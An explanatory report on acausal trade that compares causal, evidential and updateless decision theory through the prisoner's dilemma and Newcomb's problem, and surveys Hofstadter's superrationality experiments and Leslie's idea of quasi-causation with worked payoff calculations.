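# What acausal trade is, and how it differs from superrationality and other acausal cooperation

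## Choosing when your choice cannot affect the other party

Acausal trade is a proposed kind of exchange between parties who can neither contact nor influence each other. Each party gives up some of what it wants to serve the other's aims, because it expects, from reasoning alone, that the other is doing the same. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, where it is controversial because on one widely held view of rational choice no such exchange could be worth making.

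In an invented example, Mara governs a wet planet and Ivo a dry one, in galaxies so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Mara wants the universe to contain stone towers, and she does not mind where they stand or whether she ever sees them. Ivo feels the same way about gardens. With a year's labour, Mara's people, who have plenty of water but hardly any rock, can build one tower or plant three gardens, while Ivo's people can build three towers or plant one garden. If each ruler makes what they want themselves, the universe gains one tower and one garden. If each makes what the other wants, it gains three of each, which both rulers prefer.

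Neither ruler can propose this bargain or check that the other has kept it. Mara can only reason that a large universe probably contains someone in Ivo's position, and that he is probably thinking about someone in hers. Planting gardens will not cause anyone to build a tower. Could she still have a good reason to plant them?

(The case works only because Mara cares about towers she will never see. Had she wanted them for the view, Ivo would have had nothing to offer her.)

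Acausal cooperation means that agents help each other even though their choices don't influence each other. In this report, acausal trade is the kind of acausal cooperation in which agents with different aims exchange benefits, as Mara and Ivo would. Some writers use "trade" more broadly.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Mara and Ivo face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the familiar story a little later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who offers the same terms to two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve token sentences on a firearms charge. Game theorists call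 staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting".

For Mara and Ivo, cooperating means making what the other wants. Counting towers for Mara and gardens for Ivo, the outcomes are these:

| | Ivo raises towers (cooperates) | Ivo plants a garden (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara plants gardens (cooperates)** | Mara 3, Ivo 3 | Mara 0, Ivo 4 |
| **Mara raises a tower (defects)** | Mara 4, Ivo 0 | Mara 1, Ivo 1 |

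If Ivo cooperates, Mara gets three towers by cooperating and four by defecting. If he defects, she gets none by cooperating and one by defecting. She gets one more tower by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it is the better act whatever the other player does. Ivo can reason the same way about gardens, so if both follow the dominance argument, they end up with one each when they could have had three.

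Mara can use the argument without knowing that Ivo is rational, or even what he wants, because it depends only on her own payoffs. This makes it a serious obstacle to the idea that strangers might trade when neither can affect the other.

Ordinary trade has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two people who each prefer the other's cap to their own. Each values their own cap at V and the other's at k times V, where k is greater than one, and must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. If V is one and k is three, the payoffs are exactly Mara's. People who swap caps in real life can refuse to let go until the other person does, or can remember being cheated the next time they meet. Mara and Ivo play a one-shot game with nobody to enforce a deal.

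### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The predictor put a million dollars in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. Nothing the agent does now can change what the box contains.

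A dominance argument applies here too, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Someone who takes both can expect the sure $1,000 plus a 1% chance of $1,000,000, which comes to $11,000. Both arguments look sound, but they support opposite choices. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

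Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. He gave the prisoners Newcomb's sums of money. Each may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. Like the agent in Newcomb's problem, neither prisoner can affect whether their own million arrives. The remaining difference is the condition for receiving it. In the dilemma, the other prisoner must leave a thousand dollars, while in Newcomb's problem someone must have predicted that the agent would leave the thousand.

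Lewis closed this gap in steps. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the agent cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as there is some process whose result would support one. An excellent process would be to put a replica of the agent in the same predicament and see what it does. The most readily available replica of a person, though usually a poor one, is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma. Lewis therefore described a prisoner's dilemma as "two Newcomb Problems side by side".

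The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez among those who think the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ significantly. Neal argues that the dilemma is closer to his own simplified variant, the "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which he hopes readers will more easily see the case for the dominant act. But a defender of acausal trade does not need the two problems to be identical, only that Mara, like the agent in Newcomb's problem, is weighing an act that may be evidence of a benefit it does not cause, and Lewis's argument makes that hard to deny.

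This does not mean that she should cooperate. Lewis thought the answer to both puzzles was to take the thousand, no matter how alike the prisoners were.

### What three decision theories recommend against an exact copy

The clearest test is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses Lewis's payoffs for this case. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins sit in separate rooms, and both know they reason the same way.

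Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Even if she is nearly certain that her twin will match her choice, she gives this no weight, because her choice does not cause the match. She treats the probability that the twin cooperates as the same whichever option she picks. Whatever that probability is, defecting gets her a thousand dollars more, so she defects. Her twin does too, and each leaves with a thousand dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes this point by distinguishing efficacy from auspiciousness: a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them, so the fact that cooperating would be a good sign is no reason to cooperate.

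Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. She estimates how likely her twin is to cooperate given that she cooperates, and how likely given that she defects. For an exact copy, these probabilities are close to one and close to zero. She would expect a million dollars on learning that she had cooperated and a thousand on learning that she had defected, so she cooperates. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* describes people who take one box as seeing a choice between a million and a thousand, and an evidential agent sees the twin's dilemma the same way.

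An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that would have been best to adopt before learning which situation she is in. Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as an algorithm that receives an input and must return an output. In choosing the output, the algorithm takes into account every place where the same algorithm, or a logically equivalent one, runs on that input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out a version in which the agent first compares policies, each of which specifies an output for every possible input. She picks the policy with the highest expected value, then looks up her answer when the input comes.

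One of Dai's examples shows why the timing matters. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays her $10,000 only if he predicts she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now seems pointless, and agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse, although they would have agreed to pay before the toss. The updateless agent pays because, before the toss, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

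Against an exact copy, the updateless agent reasons that her twin is running her own algorithm on the same input. Whatever output she chooses will appear in both rooms, so she cooperates. Being willing to choose a policy in advance is not enough to get this result. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a close relative of UDT, in which the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) warns that if such an agent models only physical causes, her twin's policy does not depend on hers, and choosing between policies will not get her to cooperate. She must also treat the twin's choice as a logical consequence of her own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which we expect to give the same answer to the same sum even though neither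 affects the other.

### How much dependence is enough

Ivo is not a copy of Mara, and most real candidates for acausal trade won't be copies of each other either. For them, the question is how closely the two parties' choices are linked, and a little algebra helps answer it.

Say that helping costs Mara an amount c, and that being helped is worth b to her. Let q1 be the chance that Ivo helps if she helps, and q0 the chance that he helps if she does not. If she helps, she can expect q1 × b − c. If she does not, she can expect q0 × b. Helping is the better choice when

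q1 × b − c > q0 × b, which is to say, when q1 − q0 > c/b.

The left-hand side, q1 − q0, is the *dependence*, which is how much more likely the other party is to help if one helps than if one does not, even though neither party influences the other. Mara loses one tower by helping and gains three by being helped, so c is 1, b is 3, and the threshold is one third.

This is elementary arithmetic, not any author's theory of acausal trade. It assumes that the loss from helping and the benefit it brings are the same whatever the other party does, as in the table above, and that Mara values a third tower as much as a first.

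The formula implies that Mara's confidence that Ivo will help is not, by itself, a reason for her to help. Suppose she thinks the chance that he helps is 90% if she helps and 70% if she does not. Ivo is then likely to build towers for her either way, and the dependence is only 0.2. Helping gives her 2.7 towers on average and raising her own gives her 3.1, so she should keep her labour for herself. Now suppose the chances are 60% and 20%. Ivo is less likely to help in either case, but the dependence is 0.4. Helping now gives her 1.8 towers on average and raising her own gives her 1.6, so she should help.

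Lewis had already found the same threshold in another form. He defined the estimated reliability as the average of the probability that the replica matches the agent when she takes the thousand and the probability that it matches her when she leaves it. He showed that, on the non-causal theory, leaving the thousand has the higher expected value when the reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the present notation, r is c/b and the reliability is (q1 + 1 − q0)/2, so his condition reduces to q1 − q0 > c/b.

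With Lewis's sums, the required reliability is only 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss, because one prize is a thousand times the other. When the gap is smaller, cooperation requires a closer resemblance between the two people. Mara can at best triple her towers, so the same formula requires a reliability above two thirds, and it is far from obvious that a stranger in another galaxy would match her choice that often.

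Decision theories differ in how they set q1 and q0. A follower of CDT counts only what her act would cause. When the parties are causally isolated, so that neither's choice can affect the other's, she sets q1 equal to q0. The dependence is then zero, which cannot justify any sacrifice. Neal argues for an unusual exception in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts, and such a simulation would be conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Neal concludes that even a follower of CDT should then take one box.

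A follower of EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so any correlation counts, including one due to a common cause (an earlier fact that shapes both choices and makes them match). Critics think EDT counts too many correlations. In their stock example, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should smoke, because they count a correlation only when the other party computes or accurately models the agent's decision, and a lesion does neither.

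Their approach also allows for degrees of dependence. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models an opponent whose choice has an 80% chance of matching the agent's. If Ivo were such an opponent, the dependence would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, well above one third.

The 80% figure is hard to justify. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) points out that EDT yields no verdict in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma until someone supplies explicit probabilities for the common causes. UDT has a similar problem. Dai gave his algorithm a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what follows logically from its own output, and he said that how to handle such uncertainty was an open problem. The difficulty does not arise with an exact copy, but Ivo is not one. A threshold of one third is of limited use to Mara if she cannot tell whether her dependence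 on him is 0.4 or 0.04.

Writers who believe in acausal cooperation disagree about where the dependence between the parties' choices could come from. Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality relies on similar reasoners reaching similar answers, which fits a twin better than it fits Ivo, who wants gardens. On another view, each party acts on what it expects the other to do, so very different agents might trade if they could predict each other well enough. Writers also disagree about what counts as acausal trade. Must the parties be completely cut off from each other, or is it enough that neither one's choice affects the other's? If Mara and Ivo had both wanted towers, would helping each other still have been a trade, and if not, what would have been missing? Would it still be a trade if Ivo had lived on Mara's planet a thousand years before her, so that his towers, like the million in the box,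 were either already there or not when she chose?

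## Hofstadter's superrationality: like reasoners reach like answers

Mara needs some reason to think that Ivo will choose as she does. Douglas Hofstadter, an artificial-intelligence researcher who wrote a column for *Scientific American*, offered one in June 1983. He argued that if there is a right answer to the question of what to do, everyone who reasons well about it should find the same answer, however far apart they are. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprinted the argument with a sequel and some second thoughts.

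Hofstadter was not the first to make this argument. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) traces it to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who did not press it very hard. Hofstadter named it, added several new puzzles, and tried it out on twenty of his friends.

### The argument

Hofstadter considers a prisoner's dilemma in which all the players are rational, face the same payoffs, and know this about one another. He points out that a valid argument has to convince anyone who can follow it, so if there is a valid argument for either cooperating or defecting, every player will find it and make that choice. This rules out outcomes in which some players cooperate and others exploit them. Each player wins more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects, so a rational player cooperates, even when thinking only of their own winnings.

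Hofstadter compares this to long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California are both dividing 507 by 13. Before working it out, the girl guesses that the answer is 49, or maybe 39, but she knows the boy will get the same answer she does. They both get 39 without communicating, because arithmetic is the same in both places.

Hofstadter knew that "if I choose C, everyone will" sounds like a belief in magic, and he blamed the word "choose". The girl works out 39 rather than choosing it, and he wanted his players to think of themselves as working out C in the same way.

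The argument is supposed to hold even if the other players have already sealed their answers in envelopes. Suppose the envelopes contain answers to the division problem. You have written 49, but you check your working and correct it to 39. You now expect the other players to have written 39 too. Your correction changes your belief about their answers, not the answers themselves. Hofstadter thinks a player who reasons her way from D to C should revise her expectations in the same way.

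Hofstadter compares a player who hopes to be the only defector to a music lover who has to miss one of two concerts. She wishes her friend Jane would go to the one she is missing, because Jane's taste is exactly like hers and Jane's report would be nearly as good as being there. But because their tastes are the same, Jane will choose the same concert she does.

Hofstadter called a group of people superrational if each is rational, expects the others to be rational, expects them to expect the same of everyone else, and so on. His definition is recursive, since superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers when they decide what to do. He thought this apparent regress ended quickly, because once all the players see that their positions are the same, each need only ask which choice would be best for her if everybody made it.

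Demski notes in a wiki entry that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. Demski infers from the examples the principle that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy as well as their own.

### Twenty friends and a letter

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and invited them to play a game for money provided by *Scientific American*. Each was to telephone him with one letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would be played against each of the other nineteen players' letters. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each, two defectors would earn $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would earn $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected, while a lone defector would get $95. He asked them not to consult anyone and to try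 to earn as much as possible for themselves, whether or not others earned more.

Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector took $5 from six encounters and $1 from thirteen, which comes to $43. Each cooperator took $3 from five encounters and nothing from the rest, which comes to $15.

Most of the defectors he quotes gave some version of the dominance argument. David Policansky said that all he knew about the two options was that D paid more than C. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost a night's sleep over it, but he kept returning to the thought that nothing he did would affect anybody else. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on how cooperation can succeed when the same players meet repeatedly, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner thought of Newcomb's problem, got lost trying to work out what everyone would expect of everyone else, and reluctantly defected.

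Some participants did cooperate, but Hofstadter quotes none who did so for the reason he had in mind. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Scott Buresh came closest. He assumed that the others were thinking the same things he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and made a good guess that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then worked out that his best reply to six or seven cooperators was to defect. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had used his own inclinations to predict everyone else's, but had then treated his final decision as if it had no bearing on theirs.

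According to Dhami and al-Nowaihi's *Evidential equilibria* (2013), players who are unsure what others will do in a one-shot game often treat their own choice as evidence about what like-minded players will do. They regard this as a heuristic or bias, a description Hofstadter would not have used.

The result doesn't refute Hofstadter's argument, which is about players who are rational and know that the others are too. He had told his friends that they were all very bright, but not that everyone was to decide by reason alone, and he later wished he had. The result does undermine the hope that clever people who receive the same letter will reason alike. Even a married couple among the players, Dorothy and Peter Denning, gave opposite answers.

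The six cooperators also don't show that the argument partly worked. *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006) reports that somewhat more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, which is a higher rate than among Hofstadter's friends. Binmore, a game theorist, attributes the laboratory cooperation to social norms that people bring from everyday life.

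### How alike the players have to be

Hofstadter states his argument for players who reason identically, but it is easy to work out what a partial resemblance would do. Let m be the chance that another player's letter matches hers, whichever letter she picks. Putting Hofstadter's numbers into the expected-payoff formulas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cooperator can expect 3m dollars from each encounter and a defector can expect 5(1 − m) + m. Cooperating is better when

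3m > 5 − 4m, which is to say, when m > 5/7.

The threshold is about 71%. Playing nineteen people at once doesn't change it, because both sides of the comparison are multiplied by nineteen. Mara needed a match two thirds of the time, and Lewis's prisoners barely more than half the time.

Suppose a player has no idea how many people in her position would cooperate, and considers every proportion equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result in probability, the chance that the next person chooses as she does is two thirds. This is just short of the 5/7 (about 71%) needed to justify cooperating, so she should defect. If she already knows something about how people behave in such games, her own choice is even weaker evidence of what the next person will do.

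Hofstadter moves between two kinds of likeness, in how groups behave and in how individuals reason. The first seven telephone calls ran five to two in favour of defecting, and he observed that one might extrapolate to a final result of about 14 to 6, which turned out to be exactly right. He justified such forecasts by saying that people under similar pressures behave similarly on the whole, as voters in distant counties do. But a forecast of how many people will defect can be accurate even if my choice and yours are unconnected. For cooperation to be worthwhile, he needs the stronger claim that the same reasoning determines everyone's answer.

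A superrational player can earn more by cooperating even if some of the others aren't superrational. Suppose that k of the other nineteen players are superrational and will decide as she does, while the rest will defect. She gets 3k dollars if the superrational players cooperate and $19 if they defect, so she does better by cooperating if k is at least seven. She needs more like-minded players if some of the others would cooperate regardless, because she gets $5 from each unconditional cooperator if she defects and only $3 if she cooperates. With six unconditional cooperators, she needs at least nine players who think as she does. There is no sign that Hofstadter's friends included nearly that many, so a superrational thinker who knew them well should have defected.

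### When identical acts are bad for everyone

Superrational players can end up doing different things. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers twenty rational thinkers a chance to win a billion dollars by sending a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one of them sends a telegram, that person gets the billion. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The twenty may not look for one another or agree to share the prize.

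Nobody wins if all twenty players send telegrams or if none do. Hofstadter's solution is for each to send a telegram with the same probability p. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is 20 × p × (1 − p)^19, which is greatest when p is 1/20. So each player should roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 37.7% of the time, and each player has about a 1.9% chance of winning the billion. About 36% of the time, nobody sends a telegram.

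Almost all the players will roll a losing number, and each of them will be tempted to send a telegram anyway, since they can't win without one. Hofstadter replies that a player who would ignore a bad roll never decided to abide by the die. If the others reason the same way, they will also ignore their rolls, and twenty telegrams will arrive. Wei Dai's updateless agent likewise sticks to its policy after losing the coin toss.

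Choosing at random doesn't help superrational players in the letter game. If two players each cooperate with probability p, each can expect 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which keeps rising until p reaches one. Randomizing would help if the temptation to defect were large enough. If a lone defector earned $10 instead of $5, each player could expect 1 + 8p − 6p² dollars, which peaks at about $3.67 when p is two thirds. Certain cooperation would earn each of them only $3. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls prisoner's dilemmas of this kind "impure". Superrational players in these games should agree on a probability of cooperating, and some will happen to defect against players who cooperate.

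### Wolf's dilemma

Bob Wolf, a friend of Hofstadter's and a mathematician who specialised in logic, was sure the right answer to the letter was D. He called the game a paradox with no rational solution and said he would therefore defect. Hofstadter asked how he could say "therefore" if there was no rational solution. Neither could persuade the other, but under pressure Wolf came up with a game of his own.

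Twenty people from the same high-school class sit in separate cubicles, each with a button, and have ten minutes to think. Anyone who pushes their button gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it was obvious that one should hold back, and he was amazed when Wolf said he would push even if the other nineteen were logicians.

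The two games have different incentives. A defector in a prisoner's dilemma hopes the other player will cooperate, while someone who pushes the button in Wolf's dilemma fears that somebody else will push. Nobody can gain by being the only one to push, because the lone pusher gets $100 instead of $1,000. Game theorists would class Wolf's dilemma with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare alone. If everyone else holds back, holding back is in one's own interest even on the standard view, so the only problem is trusting the others to do so.

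Hofstadter called the way trust can collapse "reverberant doubt". A player thinks that one of the twenty might hesitate, which makes her hesitate a little herself. Then she realises that if she is hesitating, the others probably are too, which is much more worrying than one waverer. It now seems likely that somebody will push, so she had better push, and she has to assume that the others have reached the same conclusion. Hofstadter noticed that quick thinkers reach this conclusion sooner than slow ones.

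Holding back is worth more than $100 on average only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%. If each of them has a 5% chance of pushing, that chance is about 38%, and she should hold back. If each has a 12% chance of pushing, it falls to about 9%, and she should push. A small doubt therefore doesn't change what she should do, but each round of reflection can make the doubt bigger.

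This is awkward for Hofstadter because the doubter reasons much as a superrational player does. Both conclude that what they find in their own minds must also be in everyone else's. Superrational players who were certain of one another would never begin to doubt, but a player who is only fairly sure can use the same inference to talk herself out of cooperating.

### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter ended his June column by offering readers a real lottery. Anyone could enter by sending a postcard with a number on it, which would count as that many entries. The prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. A reader who wrote "100" would be a hundred times as likely to win as one who wrote "1", but would also make the prize smaller.

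He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. He thought each of them should have rolled a die with 6,667 faces, or used a table of random numbers, and sent in a single entry only if a chosen face came up. One or two entries would probably have arrived. There was a 22% chance that none would, but the average prize would still have been nearly $520,000.

More than 2,000 readers replied. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 asked for a million, and 14 asked for a googolplex, which is a one followed by a googol zeros. Some used mathematical logic to define numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the biggest. The prize was too small to be worth working out, and he never knew who had won.

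Hofstadter harshly criticized the people who sent in a "1" and congratulated themselves on cooperating. He said the real cooperators were the readers who had rolled a die, lost, and stayed out. A few wrote to tell him so, and another, in a mailing-list message headed *Superrationality*, recalled doing much the same. We can't tell from the postcards how many such people there were, since nearly all of them would have sent nothing. Their number hardly mattered, because a single entry of a googolplex was enough to wipe out the prize. Hofstadter admitted that he had expected something like this, and that this was partly why he had thought the magazine's money was safe.

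### The symmetry objection

Game theorists have generally been unimpressed. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a review of a book by Axelrod, Binmore calls the argument the "Symmetry Fallacy" and credits it to Rapoport. Hofstadter had explained defection with the example of children scolded for walking on the grass, who are told to think what would happen if everyone did that. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls his mother asking a similar question and the objections he silently rehearsed.

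Critics usually accept that two rational players in the same position will do the same thing. They object that Hofstadter uses this to rule out the unequal outcomes from the start, when we can only conclude it once we know what rationality requires. The unequal outcomes are still available to the players. A player who expects the other to cooperate can get $5 by defecting instead of $3 by cooperating, so each has a reason to switch away from mutual cooperation. Neither has a reason to switch away from mutual defection, which is just as symmetric.

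The standard solution of a game is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player would gain by switching alone. Fourny (2017) points out that this approach treats the opponent's strategy as independent of one's own, so that it would have been the same had one chosen differently. Hofstadter rejects this assumption of independence for superrational players. He says that if I hold the contents of the envelopes fixed while I make up my mind, I am assuming that the logic now leading me to D has nothing to do with the logic that led the others to their answers.

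Hofstadter's argument depends largely on how a player imagines choosing differently. If she imagines her hand slipping and writing the wrong letter, she should assume the other players' answers stay the same. But if she imagines that the best argument had favored the other choice, she should assume it would have done so for everyone. The second seems closer to how people deliberate, and to that extent Hofstadter has a good reply.

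His comparison with arithmetic makes it plausible that rational players will give the same answer, but it doesn't show how they get from there to choosing C. The schoolgirl can't conclude that the answer is 49 just because she would be better off if it were. A player who asks which letter would pay best if reason recommended it to everyone seems to be doing something very similar.

Hofstadter worried about this too. He later wondered whether his faith in the argument was like faith in the sentence "This sentence is true", which can be taken as true or false without contradiction. Perhaps, he thought, no existing logic could settle whether to cooperate in a single round, and a society had to adopt an answer as an axiom. He imagined "Type I" societies, whose members think it rational to cooperate with members of other Type I societies, and "Type II" societies, whose members never think it rational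 to cooperate. He guessed that only Type I societies would survive in the long run. He may be right, but a player in a single round needs to know what to do now, and she can't work out which type of player she is facing from which societies survive in the long run.

The logician Raymond Smullyan insisted that he would defect even against his own clone, which puts him on Lewis's side. But he conceded that the problem was probably more complicated than either he or Hofstadter suspected.

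Another worry is that two players so alike that they must make the same choice aren't really two players facing a dilemma. Howard answers this with a computer program, MIRROR, that reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. In a tournament where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1, five copies of MIRROR would score 13 each, while five programs that always defect would score 9. One could also write programs that compare only the routines they use for the prisoner's dilemma. Two such programs might cooperate even if they differed in every other respect, and it would be odd to call them a single individual.

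Howard thinks his tournament makes sense of Rapoport's argument, but his programs can inspect each other, which Hofstadter's friends could not do. The programs' cooperation also breaks down very easily. If someone adds a few spaces to a copy of MIRROR, the original will fail to identify it as a copy and will defect.

### Partners in a different position

Hofstadter's players all wanted dollars for themselves, so it was clear what doing the same thing meant for them, but it is less clear for Mara and Ivo. If both plant gardens, they do the same thing in one sense, but Ivo ends up with four gardens and Mara with no towers. Their choices match in the way Mara needs only if both see the choice as between making what they want themselves and making what the other wants. The payoff table makes that description look natural, but Hofstadter gives no rule for preferring it to describing the choice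 as between gardens and towers.

The choice is harder if the two rulers are unequal. Suppose Ivo's people could build thirty towers in a year, while Mara's could still plant only three gardens, and each ruler could give any part of the year's labour to the other's project. How many days should each give? Mara can't settle this by asking what would happen if everyone in her position did the same, because Ivo isn't in her position. Gary Drescher later drew on superrationality in a more general argument for helping others, and had to face the problem of unequal positions.

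Finally, Ivo might be like Bob Wolf, a logician who knew Hofstadter well. The two argued about it at length and still reached opposite conclusions. Mara has never met Ivo and can't ask him what he thinks of the argument.

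## Leslie and Drescher: acting for the sake of what one cannot cause

Hofstadter thought that people who reason alike would make the same choice because they would all find the right argument. He said less about why Mara should treat this matching of choices as a reason to plant gardens, even though her gardens will not cause anyone to build a tower. John Leslie, a philosopher, and Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, each tried to explain why. Leslie argued that we can ensure things we do not cause. Drescher argued that we have a choice about such things, even some in the past, and that this can give us a reason to help strangers who will never help us in return.

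### Two birds with one throw

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure facing him is his double, reversed from left to right but otherwise identical. When Leslie kills a bird by throwing a stone, his double does the same to another bird in the other half of the universe.

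Leslie argues that by throwing a stone at one bird, he can ensure that his double kills another. He calls this *quasi-causation*, which means ensuring that a replica does something by doing it oneself, with no causal influence. He does not claim to have thrown both stones, because the double acts from his own motives. If Leslie sees a snake creeping up on his double, he runs because he knows there must be another snake behind him, and the double runs because of his own fear.

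Leslie thinks that throwing both justifies his confidence that the other bird is dying and guarantees that it is, because a true double could not fail to throw when he does. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) might say that the throw is merely excellent evidence of a second dead bird.

Unlike ordinary causation, quasi-causation is reciprocal. The double ensures Leslie's throw just as Leslie ensures the double's. But the effects don't multiply. If a million identical voters each ensure that all the others vote, there are still only a million votes.

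Quasi-causation can also run backwards in time. In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, a Professor Laplace predicts Leslie's choice with a computer model of him that runs faster than he does. If Leslie takes the visible thousand dollars, the model has already taken a simulated thousand, and the professor has seen this and left the opaque box empty. Leslie's act quasi-causes the model's earlier act, which causes the professor to leave the box empty. No influence travels into the past, because Leslie's act is linked to the model's without influencing it.

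### A million minutes against a thousand

The professor then arranges a prisoner's dilemma between Leslie and a computer replica. If both confess, Leslie gets a thousand minutes of freedom from prison, and if neither does, he gets a million. If he alone confesses, he gets 1,001,000 minutes. If only the replica confesses, he gets nothing. Leslie tests the replica by biting his tongue while waving his arms anticlockwise, and the figure on the screen does the same. He decides not to confess.

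The dominance argument implies that he should confess, because confessing gets him an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica does. Leslie asks us to replace the replica with an actor who watches him and tries to copy his every move. A table would still show confessing a thousand minutes ahead in each column, but this should sway nobody, because confessing would very probably make the actor confess too. Leslie thinks the table is just as misleading about the replica, since quasi-causation can guarantee a result as well as causation can.

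A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can reply that she uses the dominance argument only when her act has no effect on the other party's act, so she can reject it for the actor and accept it for the replica. The actor example shows that a payoff table alone can't settle the matter, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that quasi-causation should count in a decision.

Leslie next supposes that the replica sometimes fails to match him. He would still refuse to confess if it made mistakes 8% of the time, or 35%, or even 49%. His payoffs give these averages:

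| How often the replica fails to match | Minutes if Leslie stays silent | Minutes if Leslie confesses |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 920,000 | 81,000 |
| 35% | 650,000 | 351,000 |
| 49% | 510,000 | 491,000 |

The two options are equally good when the replica matches him 50.05% of the time. The figure was the same for Lewis's prisoners, whose prizes had the same ratio. Leslie calculates that a match rate of 50.00005% would be enough if a lone confessor gained only one minute on top of the million.

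Nozick presumed that everyone would take both of Newcomb's boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Leslie replied that he certainly would not. At 60%, taking one box is worth $600,000 on average and taking both is worth $401,000.

Leslie thinks it makes no difference whether a computer gets his choices wrong 8% of the time because of a faulty electricity supply or because its model of him is crude. He therefore sees no reason to confine the argument to computers, since another person in the same predicament is also a crude replica of him. For some payoffs, the argument works even if the replica is very crude.

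### Which resemblances count

Suppose two people each swallow twenty aspirins, one hoping it will cure him and the other hoping it will kill him. Leslie says that neither quasi-causes the other's act, because the match does not come from any similarity in their natures. He contrasts them with colonels who have no contact with one another but all refuse the same disgusting order. Shared decency or training caused each of them to refuse. Leslie thinks each colonel also quasi-causes the others' refusals, and can be confident of doing so only because of what the colonels have in common.

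Leslie does not extend quasi-causation to the common cause. Suppose a gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them a disease. A man who smokes may thereby help ensure that his identical twin smokes, but not that the twin has the gene or falls ill. The standard smoking objection to EDT therefore does not apply to Leslie's view. He states this restriction without deriving it from anything more basic.

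His main real-life example is voting. If all his fellow Democrats were exactly like him, his vote would ensure tens of millions of other votes. In practice he hopes to ensure ten, a hundred or a thousand. He admits that some Republicans are like him too, so his voting also ensures that some of them vote.

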